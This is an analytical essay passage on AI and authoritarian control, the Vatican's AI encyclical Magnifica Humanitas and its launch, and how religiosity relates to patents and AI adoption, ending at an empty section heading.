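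Political control may also reduce foreign trust in a country's models, but it is hard to say how much of the distrust comes from censorship. OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) describes research in which American models also often refused to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping, so a foreign customer can't avoid such refusals entirely by buying American. The House committee found Chinese models already in wide use at American companies, which like their price and performance. It compares the models to Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, which Washington distrusts even though they don't express political views, so the committee would probably still worry about a Chinese model with no censorship.

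## Does AI help authoritarian governments keep power?

Governments use AI to control people, in addition to controlling what it says. Police in Moscow use facial recognition to arrest people who may be on their way to protests, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests*. If such tools keep a ruler in office, the ruler also keeps control of the schools and clergy that teach the official belief. On this argument, AI protects doctrine more than it threatens it, and governments have a reason to invest in it for control even if it does little for the economy.

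Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested the argument in China in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They propose that autocracy and innovation can strengthen each other if AI improves the ruler's chances of staying in power and the ruler's purchases cause further innovation, including in products unrelated to control. If both conditions hold, protests lead the police to buy AI, the AI suppresses later protests, and the purchases fund better AI.

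### Protests and police purchases

The four economists used a database of events extracted from news reports to count 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for sales by 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts with the police and other security bodies. In one, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

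When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) was one standard deviation higher, its security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Their AI purchases had hardly risen before the unrest. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police forces hired fewer people and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs, which suggests that they were using the equipment and not just displaying it.

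It is harder to find out whether AI reduced later unrest. Police buy the most equipment where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this, because it changes the amount of protest but has nothing to do with police budgets. They used a computer to find which combinations of 18 daily measures, such as thunder, rain and visibility, best predicted unrest.

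The same kind of weather produced less unrest in places with more police AI. When the weather became one standard deviation more favorable to protest, unrest rose by 0.92 standard deviations in places with an average stock of AI, but by only 0.69, or about a quarter less, where the stock was one standard deviation higher. A larger stock of AI and cameras together cut the weather's effect by more than half, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

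### Can the weather show cause and effect?

The method supports a causal reading because police can't control the weather. The economists also compared each prefecture with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as geography. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools did not clearly reduce unrest, so the result probably isn't explained just by some cities being more modern and better run.

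However, the weather alone barely predicted local unrest. The predictions became useful only when they also used data on whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day, and protests, unlike thunderstorms, are not random. For example, a wave of unpaid wages could hit some cities much harder than others and alarm their police chiefs at the same time.

The amount of AI that police had was not randomly assigned. A police force that bought AI after a protest may also have recruited informants, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. Its checks on police hiring and past unrest rule out only some of the alternative explanations.

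The estimates are also less precise than the headline result suggests. The finding that AI weakens the effect of protest weather is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of its four versions, and only at the looser 10% level in the other two. The weather-based estimate of how strongly unrest drives purchases varies with how a computer randomly divides the data. The main figure is 0.38, but the median over 100 random divisions was 0.24. That median is still slightly above the simple estimate of 0.2, so the link between unrest and purchases holds up well.

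A bigger worry is that the economists could count only protests that reached the news. If officials who buy AI also suppress reports of protests, the data will show a decline that never happened. Beraja and colleagues answer that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently from one another.

Censorship can greatly distort protest counts. *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026), from the American pro-democracy group Freedom House, logged 846 protests in China between April and June, 45% fewer than a year earlier. Freedom House thinks a censorship campaign that began in February caused much of the drop.

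### What police contracts do for companies

To test the second condition, Beraja and colleagues followed companies whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest. The table shows how many extra software products these companies had registered two years later under each comparison.

| Compared with | All software | For governments | For commercial customers |
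|---|---|---|---|
| Companies without a contract | 10.7 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Companies with other government contracts from similar places | 9.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| The same, allowing for company size and contract value | 4.0 | −0.1 | 2.0 |

The first comparison amounts to an increase of about 49%. One likely reason is that a company can train its software on police video, then use the improved software in a product for shops. Companies with these police contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, although only about 1% of them ever exported anything.

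None of the figures in the last row is statistically distinguishable from zero. The economists object that this adjustment removes too much, because a generous contract is one way the police help a company. When they use the weather to predict unrest, the adjusted advantage is again about four products, this time statistically significant. The commercial figures also rely on a program that correctly identified the intended customer only 72% of the time.

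Beraja and colleagues call most of these registered products "micro-inventions" rather than breakthroughs. They do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. They also could not check whether the police contracts drew engineers away from other kinds of AI, such as language models.

### Selling surveillance abroad

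China also sells these systems to other governments. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was second with 215.

Compared with trade in other advanced technologies, autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. American exports showed no such bias. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, but mature democracies were not. Police forces within China were likewise more likely to buy surveillance AI during unrest.

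Elections tended to become less fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Only one of the 21 that bought the most became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. These numbers are small, and Beraja and colleagues think that the purchases and the less fair elections may both result from a move towards tighter control.

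*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI matters most for governments that are still becoming autocratic. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and informants before it added AI. A government without such a network can now buy some of the same capability as a package.

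### Why do people still protest?

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer study of China, supports the idea that AI matters more than cameras. It uses 8.2 million street images to locate cameras and compares them with 136,330 protests. Cities whose police had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The number of cameras alone made no reliable difference across a city. Protests were less common within 200 metres of the most heavily watched places and perhaps slightly more common a little further away, so people may have moved down the street. The study doesn't prove that facial recognition reduced protests, but it finds a similar pattern to *AI-tocracy* using nearly fifteen times as many events.

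Chinese people nevertheless protest often. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counted 5,343 events that year, 44% more than in 2024. Carrozza and colleagues see such increases as a reason to doubt how well digital control works. But without surveillance there might have been more protests. Workers led more than half of the protests in the last quarter. A government can tolerate many small disputes over wages if it stops people from forming a national movement.

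In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that AI can't reliably find unknown opponents because there are so few of them. If ten people in a city of a million are real threats and a system classifies people correctly 99% of the time, it will flag nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. Police create new grievances if they act on every alert, but raising the threshold for alerts means missing some opponents.

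Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, because a system that was right 99.99% of the time would flag only about 100 innocent people in a million. They are more convincing when they argue that people adapt by wearing masks or inventing slang, so a system trained on last year's protesters may miss this year's.

AI works well when the police already know whom they want. In 2022, for instance, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a failure because it discredited the codes, but the officials had a list of names and could keep those people at home.

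Surveillance can also work through fear, even when it is inaccurate. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* reports an experiment in Kazakhstan in which reminders of surveillance made people less willing to express political opinions. The effect appeared mainly among people who followed foreign media.

### From cameras to chatbots

The main evidence that AI helps governments control people comes from facial recognition, but frontier AI now mostly means language models. Unlike a camera, a chatbot can tell citizens what happened in 1989 or how other countries choose their leaders. CEPA, an American think tank, argues that search engines posed little threat to authoritarian governments because censors could easily block their predictable results. A chatbot's answers are much less predictable.

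Language models can also strengthen state control. AI can censor a million online posts in less than a second and write convincing propaganda, according to the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who sent a colleague a joke about immortality after microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. The message vanished from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. Chatbots can also help the police, because a person who asks one about a banned protest leaves a record of the question.

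It is uncertain whether language models meet the first condition in *AI-tocracy*, because they help the state read and write but do the same for everyone else. Who benefits more depends heavily on filtering. China's chatbots refuse many requests for help with political organising, so the party seems to be keeping much of the benefit for itself.

The second condition looks weaker for language models. Police can give a facial-recognition company millions of hours of video that it couldn't collect alone, but a language model needs varied text, and censorship removes some of it. When *AI-tocracy* appeared, Chinese companies held the top four places in a US government test of facial recognition, but Chinese language models trail American ones. A shortage of chips is probably the main reason, but police demand has not been enough to overcome it.

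#### Do censors starve their own models?

Repression may also make AI worse at censorship. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). People who fear punishment stay silent or use coded language, so the state has few clear examples of dissent to train a model on. Yang tested the idea on 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, using a real company's model for scoring political sensitivity, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). The AI was less accurate the more censorship and repression there had already been.

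A government could fill the gap in its data with posts from freer countries. In a 2023 article, Yang argues that autocracies have the advantage in AI partly because they can take data from democracies, according to Journal of Democracy's *Eddie Yang* page. Law, a former Hong Kong legislator in the democracy movement, is more doubtful because Chinese users' puns and slang rarely appear on foreign platforms. Law cites simulations in which foreign data didn't make up for the loss, and adds that China still employs human censors for ambiguous cases.

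The problem may be shrinking, because the current language models, which came after Yang's test, learn from far more text and can follow a written rule without thousands of labelled examples. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested were good at recognising criticism of the government, but the requests were in ordinary language, and a new pun would be a harder test.

Better models won't solve the related problem of badly informed rulers. If citizens hide their opinions and local officials report good news to please their superiors, an AI summary of what they say will be wrong too, and may look more authoritative than a human report. Separating uses doesn't help, because even an unfiltered model can't summarize complaints that people were afraid to write down.

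### How much of the spending is about control?

Surveillance costs much less than frontier AI. Beraja and colleagues knew the values of only about 5% of Chinese export deals, and the median of those was $22.5 million. The $3 billion that the Saudi company HUMAIN invested in xAI would pay for more than 130 deals of that size.

The desire to control citizens explains little of what the Gulf monarchies spend on AI. They do want surveillance technology, and at least one Chinese company has announced a sale of it to Saudi Arabia. But a minority stake in Anthropic doesn't help the police in Abu Dhabi identify people. Data centres are a little more useful for surveillance, because a government can search its citizens' data more easily when the servers are in the country, but 5 gigawatts is far more than the police would need to monitor the UAE's roughly 11 million people.

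The motive is stronger in China, where the government already spends heavily on control. Law cites an estimate by a Taiwanese defence institute that China spent 1,332 billion yuan ($198.5 billion) on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance. If AI cut that spending by 5%, the government would save about $10 billion a year. Law says it is still unclear whether AI has made stability maintenance cheaper overall. The motive accounts well for police purchases of AI, but not for Chinese companies training models to write software for paying customers.

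Iran best fits the idea that governments invest in AI to keep power, because sanctions hamper economic uses of AI more than its use in policing. But Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that cameras did not prevent the mass protests there in January 2026, and that the government survived by shooting people.

Control can't explain the Holy See's interest in AI, since Vatican City has fewer than a thousand residents to watch.

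## Why does the Vatican engage with AI when it builds none?

Catholic Church leaders have been meeting technology executives for nearly a decade, and in May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a papal teaching letter, to AI. Money, military power and surveillance can't explain the Holy See's interest. Vatican City has no industry for AI to speed up, and its army is the Swiss Guard, about 135 men who protect the pope.

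The pope has influence that doesn't depend on building AI. He teaches about 1.4 billion Catholics, though he can't make them agree with him. His diplomats deal with more than 180 states, and he can invite people to Rome who would rarely meet otherwise. He also makes law for Vatican City. His most practical influence may come through Catholic institutions, which include more than 200,000 schools and kindergartens and more than 5,000 hospitals. Dioceses and religious orders run most of these. He can't simply order a hospital in Ohio to cancel a software contract, but its managers have to take his teaching seriously.

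The Vatican's example shows that a religious authority can take an interest in AI without expecting growth or security from it. But teaching and convening meetings cost little, so the example doesn't show that belief alone would lead other ideological states to spend billions on data centres.

The Holy See probably wants to keep its influence over moral questions that AI companies have started to answer without it. A Catholic who once asked a priest whether to forgive a brother can now ask a chatbot, and engineers in San Francisco have influenced the reply. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the Industrial Revolution, and that AI raised similar problems.

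### From private talks to the Rome Call

The Vatican's contacts with the technology industry began with the Minerva Dialogues, private conversations between church leaders and executives from companies such as Google and LinkedIn, according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). In March 2023 Pope Francis told participants that data alone can't measure a person's value. Because the talks are private, outsiders can't tell whether they led any executive to change a product.

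The *Rome Call for AI Ethics* was the first public result of the Vatican's work with the industry. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that works on bioethics, signed it with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and an Italian government minister. The signatories committed to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

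A person can accept all six principles of the Rome Call for AI Ethics without believing in God, so other faiths could join easily. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it in January 2023. The Muslim signatories included the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, whose head, Abdallah bin Bayyah, also chairs the UAE's state fatwa council. Buddhist, Hindu, Sikh and other leaders signed in Hiroshima in July 2024.

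The Call has no inspectors or penalties, but it singles out facial recognition as a technology that needs regulation, which allows a rough test of its influence. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress had regulated it. Both signatories acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and Amazon, which had not signed the Call, paused its own police sales in the same week. The protests are a better explanation than the Call because they also account for Amazon's decision.

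Microsoft's signature also did not stop it from cutting an ethics team in early 2023. The team had helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.

### Rules for the Vatican and its priests

Vatican City adopted AI rules in December 2024, and they took effect on 1 January 2025. They ban AI that discriminates, manipulates people subliminally or excludes people with disabilities. Judges may use AI to organise their work and do research, but they must interpret the law themselves. A five-member commission monitors how Vatican offices use AI.

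Much of this resembles European Union law, but one unusual clause forbids uses that conflict with the pope's mission or the integrity of the Church. Much like China's rule on core socialist values, it makes loyalty to an institution a condition of lawful use. But the Vatican's rule affects only a few thousand employees and residents, who can read whatever they like on their phones, while China's affects what more than a billion people can ask a chatbot.

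Four weeks later, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on human and artificial intelligence. It denies that machines think and warns that a few powerful companies control the main AI applications. It also takes seriously some researchers' fear that AI weapons could threaten humanity's survival.

The Church can decide more easily than Sunni Islam which religious jobs a machine may do, because only an ordained priest can hear confession or say Mass. In April 2024 the American group Catholic Answers accidentally tested this limit when it launched an animated chatbot priest named Father Justin. The chatbot offered a user absolution and approved of baptising a baby in Gatorade. Within days the group removed the chatbot's clerical collar and title.

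Preaching is less clear-cut, because a priest can read out a text somebody else wrote. In February 2026 Leo told the priests of Rome not to use AI to prepare homilies, on the grounds that a homily shares the preacher's own faith. He had already refused to authorise an AI version of himself that would give anyone a personal audience.

### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on factory labour that founded modern Catholic social teaching. Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026) gives the new encyclical's length as 42,000 words in five chapters. The Vatican also formed a study group on AI around the same time.

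#### Limits and the human person

Leo's account of the person starts from human limits. The encyclical treats these limits as part of what a person is, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026). Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrine department, said at the launch that people usually think of progress as overcoming such limits. He added that Christians also hope to go beyond themselves, but through God rather than a technological upgrade.

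This puts Leo at odds with transhumanists, who want technology to remove ageing, forgetting and perhaps death. He isn't arguing against medicine, but it is hard to say which limits people should accept, since eyeglasses and vaccines also overcome limits and no pope objects to them.

In his own summary, an address published by the Holy See Press Office as *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo said that nobody should reduce a person to productivity, "cognitive performance" or data. If a person's worth came from solving problems, a machine that solved them better would be worth more. Leo avoids that conclusion by basing human worth on freedom, an inner life and a calling to love and worship.

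#### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo uses two biblical stories about construction. At Babel, people who share one language build a tower to make a name for themselves, and God scatters them and confuses their speech. In the other story, Nehemiah finds the walls of Jerusalem in ruins and gets discouraged families to rebuild them together.

Building is bad in the Babel story and good in Nehemiah's, so Leo can't be telling engineers to stop. The stories differ in who builds and why. A few companies training one model to answer in every language are easy to compare to Babel's builders. Nehemiah's example is harder to follow because families in Jerusalem could each repair a section of the wall, while hardly anyone can help build a frontier model. Leo said that those who design AI and those it affects must build the future together, but he didn't explain how the people affected would have a say.

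#### Work and ownership

Leo XIV compares today's workers with the factory families of 1891. He said he had heard "very troubling accounts" of algorithms that use prejudiced data to deny people health care, jobs and security. The comparison is useful because Leo XIII made specific demands. While defending private property against socialism, he told employers to pay a living wage and supported workers' right to organise.

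Leo XIV inherits the doctrine that God intended the earth's goods for everyone. Private owners may keep their property, but they have duties to people who own nothing. In 1991, John Paul II extended the idea to know-how and technology, which he wrote were becoming as important a form of property as land. Under that doctrine, a company may own a model but owes something to the people whose writing trained it and to those whose jobs it replaces. The doctrine leaves it to politics to decide how much the company owes and who collects it.

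Leo wants governments to answer some of them. In his address he said that every great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control". Public control could mean anything from safety inspections to state ownership, though he probably doesn't mean nationalisation, since the Church defends property. Public control also depends on a government that people can trust. China's government, for example, has a great deal of control over AI and uses it to hide the killings of 1989.

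#### War and "disarming" AI

Leo admitted that "disarmed" is a strong word and said he chose it to attract attention. He defined disarming AI as freeing it from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He compared AI to nuclear energy, which the Church accepts for peaceful purposes while campaigning against nuclear weapons.

So Leo is asking for something close to a separation of AI's uses, based on harm rather than doctrine, and not for AI to be dismantled. Separating civilian from military uses works tolerably well for nuclear technology because inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and fuel for a power station falls far short of bomb grade. An AI model has no equivalent measurement, and the same model can summarise both a patient's notes and a list of bombing targets.

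Leo's definition also covers much more than weapons. An algorithm that wrongly refuses someone a mortgage excludes that person, but "disarming" is an odd word for correcting it. The broad definition helps Leo reach parents and teachers as well as generals, but it gives diplomats little to write into a treaty. His most concrete worry is increasingly autonomous weapons that people can barely govern. Francis was more precise at the G7 summit in June 2024, where he asked leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

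The nuclear precedent suggests that the Holy See has limited power. It was among the first to ratify the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined.

### Is this doctrinal adaptation?

Leo mostly applies older doctrine to a new subject. The emphasis on each person and "the whole man" comes from Paul VI, the sections on labour continue Leo XIII's teaching, and the view of machines matches *Antiqua et Nova*. Anna Rowlands, a political theologian who spoke at the launch, called the encyclical a new synthesis of Christian social teaching. Giraud's *Beyond Anti-Modernism and Techno-Optimism* also examines the older papal traditions it draws on. The encyclical's newest idea is to extend disarmament to a general-purpose technology, which adds a demand but doesn't change existing doctrine.

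The Church adapted its doctrine when it accepted religious freedom. Nineteenth-century popes had rejected religious freedom, and in 1864 Pius IX condemned the proposition that the pope should reconcile himself with progress, liberalism and modern civilisation. In 1965 a council of the world's bishops endorsed religious freedom. Leo XIV did not have to reverse an earlier position on AI, because the Church had never condemned it. In the terms of *Forbidden Fruits*, the clergy did not need to repair doctrine because the discovery had not yet contradicted it.

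It might do so later, and a speaker at the launch hinted at how. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads the company's research into what happens inside AI models. According to BestHub's *What Anthropic Co‑founder Chris Olah Said at the Vatican on AI Ethics*, he said his team had found evidence of introspection and of internal states that function like joy, fear and unease. He added that nobody yet knows what these states mean.

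Catholic doctrine could accommodate some of this fairly easily. Thomas Aquinas held that animals have feelings but no immortal soul, so a model that felt fear would resemble a dog more than a person. Evidence that a machine freely chose between good and evil would be much harder to accommodate. Leo's wording leaves a little room, because he said that no machine can "replace or block" a person's inner life, which is a weaker claim than saying no machine could have one.

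### An AI company at the launch

Popes don't normally present their own encyclicals; Vatican officials and invited experts usually do it in the press office (Colsy, 2026, *Vatican to present Pope Leo XIV’s first encyclical on May 25*). This time Leo himself spoke, in the Synod Hall, to diplomats, officials and journalists. Three cardinals, two theologians and Olah spoke before him.

Olah said that every frontier laboratory, including Anthropic, faces pressures that can sometimes get in the way of "doing the right thing", the Catholic Times reports. According to the National Catholic Reporter, the pressures he named were staying in business, keeping up with the research frontier, geopolitics, and human pride and ambition. According to The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered*, he argued that the laboratories can't be left to develop frontier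 AI by themselves, an argument that no leader of a major AI company had made on so large a stage.

According to BestHub's summary, he also asked for the Church's help with three questions: what the world owes the poor if AI replaces their labour, what a good human life looks like alongside AI, and what the models themselves are. The first is the most urgent for Catholic social teaching. A rich country could tax its AI companies and compensate its own workers, but no mechanism exists to share the gains with workers in countries that have no AI companies.

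Leo thanked Olah by name and accepted his "invitation to walk together". He did not mention any other technologist or company in his address.

### Moral cover or a hearing?

That public thanks helped Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were each worth hundreds of billions of dollars and preparing to go public at valuations near a trillion. *Pope Leo presents Magnifica Humanitas* (Álvarez Cuadrado, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Trump administration because it had refused to let its technology be used for certain military purposes. A company in that position benefits from being publicly associated with a pope who condemns autonomous weapons. Anthropic published Olah's speech on its site and presented it as part of an initiative to widen the conversation about AI (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica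 humanitas"*, 2026).

Olah's candour doesn't refute the charge of moral cover, because a company can welcome critics and still ignore them. Guzik reports in *Anthropic’s Christopher Olah urges global moral oversight of AI at Vatican presentation* that Olah asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". Giving an outside body the power to stop a release would have been a much larger concession, and Olah did not offer that.

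The military dispute is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic took a position that angered its own government before it received any praise in Rome. However, Anthropic refused only certain military uses, and a company can sincerely object to such uses while also having a commercial interest in appearing ethical.

In return, the Church reached people who don't read encyclicals. Technology sites covered the launch because an AI founder was on stage. Leo didn't appear to soften his message in exchange, since he used the word "disarmed" and talked about domination and death while Olah sat in the room. Olah's effect on the coverage is hard to separate from the effect of the pope appearing in person, which was unusual.

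Wagman (2026) thinks governments should pay attention when Silicon Valley and the Holy See agree that AI companies can't govern themselves. She notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called AI companies the "next tier of risk". But the two sides don't necessarily agree for the same reasons. Pope Leo wants public control because he worries about domination and exclusion. A company might share that worry, or it might want rules that also bind its competitors so that it can be careful without losing customers to them.

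The exchange was therefore fair to both sides on the day, but the company's benefits are more certain. Anthropic already has the photographs, while the Church benefits from being heard only if someone in the industry later acts on what it said.

### Objections from technologists and Catholics

Silicon Valley's most direct objection to caution is that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backs AI companies, made this argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). In November 2025 he mocked a social media post in which Pope Leo asked AI developers to cultivate moral discernment, then deleted the joke.

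Leo can partly answer Andreessen's objection. He praised engineers who work on technologies that could relieve "immense suffering", and a ban on autonomous weapons would delay few medicines. In *A.I. and the human person*, Massaro (2026) finds Leo's judgements on AI's promises and risks measured. The objection is stronger against public control of the most capable models, because regulators may be holding back the same model that helps design a drug.

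Other technologists complain that the exercise is too vague. Commenters cited by BestHub said that moral language is easy to produce but audit logs are hard, and that businesses trust an AI supplier for its record-keeping and incident response. Leo would probably concede the point about expertise, since he told his audience that the Church does not have technical answers. He would reply that somebody still has to decide whether a system should have taken the actions recorded in its audit log.

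An encyclical carries considerable authority on faith and morals, but Catholics can dispute a pope's practical judgements about economics or technology. American conservatives have done so before. In 1961 *National Review*, whose editor William F. Buckley was a devout Catholic, dismissed John XXIII's encyclical on social questions with the quip "Mater sí, magistra no" (mother yes, teacher no).

The nuclear comparison also raises an old disagreement among Catholics. John Paul II said in 1982 that nuclear deterrence could be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament, but Francis later condemned even possessing the weapons. A Catholic who sides with John Paul II could argue that democracies need military AI to deter China until everybody disarms. In reply, Leo would have to explain why a race in autonomous weapons is less stable than the nuclear one. He could point out that deterrence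 depends on leaders having time to think, which fast automated weapons take away.

Another complaint is that Leo criticised no government in his address. Diplomats have to stay on speaking terms with governments, and the Holy See has a 2018 agreement with Beijing on appointing bishops, which Cardinal Joseph Zen of Hong Kong has attacked as a betrayal of Chinese Catholics. Critics like Zen could reasonably ask what "public control" means if the pope won't say which governments abuse it.

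### Effects since May 2026

The encyclical has most clearly affected discussion. Scholars at Villanova, where Leo earned a degree in mathematics, published responses, and academics were still analysing the text in November. No law or company policy clearly traces to it so far. Such a change would be hard to attribute to the encyclical, because a laboratory that tightened its rules on weapons could have done so to satisfy its staff, its insurers or a court.

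Governments are willing to listen to the Vatican on AI, but listening commits them to little. JD Vance, the American vice-president and a Catholic convert, said in May 2025 that the Church was better equipped than the US government to give moral leadership on AI. Three months earlier, he had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

Catholic hospitals could use their purchasing to press companies to follow the teaching. They treat about one in seven hospital patients in the United States, and they already refuse some treatments on doctrinal grounds. If they refused to buy software that denies care without a human decision, suppliers would have a commercial reason to change it. A doctor who approves an algorithm's refusals at one every few seconds is hardly making a decision, so the bishops would first have to agree on what counts as a human decision.

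## Does religion or official ideology slow the spread of AI?

Religious belief could slow the spread of AI if, for example, a Catholic hospital turned down AI software on moral grounds. If belief has the same effect across whole countries, AI should spread more slowly where religion is strong or the state enforces a doctrine. The main statistical evidence for this comes from patents.

### Patents and religiosity

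Bénabou and colleagues compared how religious countries are with how many patents their residents apply for. They measured religiosity with surveys from six years between 1980 and 2010, which asked whether people considered themselves religious, believed in God and attended services weekly. Each measure had between 220 and 281 observations, each covering one country in one survey year.

A country where the share of people who call themselves religious is ten percentage points higher has about 37% fewer patents per head. Religious countries also tend to be poorer, and the difference shrinks to about 21% after accounting for income, population, higher education, foreign investment, patent protection and religious freedom. It is still about 17% after also accounting for the survey year and each country's main religion.

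The same pattern appears across the 50 American states and Washington, D.C. States where the share of residents calling religion very important in their lives was ten percentage points higher had about 28% fewer patents per head in 2007, or 32% fewer after similar adjustments. All the states share a patent office and a federal government, so differences between national legal systems can't explain the result.

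The link across countries between higher religiosity and fewer patents is solid but has limits. Weekly attendance at services no longer has a statistically significant link to patents once the estimates account for a country's main religion. On the same estimates, a country with twice the income per head has about twice as many patents, and it would take a 32-point difference in religiosity to produce a gap that large. Mostly Muslim countries don't clearly have fewer patents than their income and religiosity would predict. In countries that have ever been Communist, religiosity had no significant link to patents, so the result is little help in understanding China.

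Bénabou and colleagues do not claim that religion causes the shortage of patents. Their model allows for effects in both directions, with devout societies discouraging inventors and science making inventive societies less devout. They cite a French study that used old plague outbreaks to isolate the effect of religion and found that it delayed industrial development. Another study, of 16 countries between 1930 and 1990, found that church attendance and income each affected the other. In a 2015 version of the paper, Bénabou and colleagues added that religion affects growth through literacy, thrift and civil peace, so its overall effect could still be positive.

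Patents are also an awkward test of the theory in *Forbidden Fruits*, which is about whether rulers let a discovery spread. Patents show where people invent things, but a country that invents nothing can still import a chatbot. Figures on who uses AI test the theory more directly.

### Who uses AI?

The broadest figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) ranked the UAE first, with 64.0% in late 2025, and the United States 24th, with 28.3%. By mid-2026 the share had reached 73.3% in the UAE, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), and 33.0% in the United States, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

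The table pairs five Gulf monarchies with places with roughly similar income per head at market exchange rates. The figures are for late 2025, and those for Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Oman come from Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption*.

| Gulf monarchy | AI use | Place with similar income | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 64.0% | United Kingdom | 38.9% |
| Qatar | 38.3% | Netherlands | 38.9% |
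| Saudi Arabia | 26.2% | Czech Republic | 27.8% |
| Kuwait | 19.1% | Taiwan | 28.4% |
| Oman | 24.2% | Hungary | 29.8% |

The Czech Republic is one of the least religious countries in the world, yet its people use AI only slightly more than people in Saudi Arabia. AI use is much higher in the UAE than in Britain. In the other four monarchies, it is about four points lower on average than in the countries they are paired with, so religion might have a small effect, but most of that gap comes from Kuwait and Oman. Adjusting incomes for local prices would make the Gulf states look richer and their AI use less impressive for their income.

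The monarchies also differ by up to 45 points, although Islam is the official religion in all five. Differences in devoutness probably don't explain the gap between the UAE and Kuwait. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and has used the technology in public services for years.

#### Problems with the figures

About nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, so the national figure could reach 73% even if no Emirati citizen used AI. The figure shows that the government lets residents use AI, but it gives almost no evidence about whether religious Emiratis want to. A foreign majority doesn't guarantee high use, however, since Kuwait also has one and its use is not high.

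*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft makes the estimates. Microsoft multiplies the share of Windows users who visit AI services by the share of people with a computer or tablet, then adjusts for mobile phones. But it estimates computer ownership by counting devices, so a country where office workers have two computers each and labourers have none can score the same as a country where everybody has one. The UAE has many office workers and many labourers, so its figure may be too high.

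Microsoft also has business reasons to flatter the UAE, where it invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. But it has published its method, and a bias towards the UAE wouldn't explain why Saudi Arabia's figure is so close to the Czech Republic's.

Misra and colleagues found that AI use closely follows income across countries, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean the two rankings match exactly). Some of that link comes from the method, because the formula for AI use includes computer ownership, and richer people own more computers.

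#### Poorer religious countries

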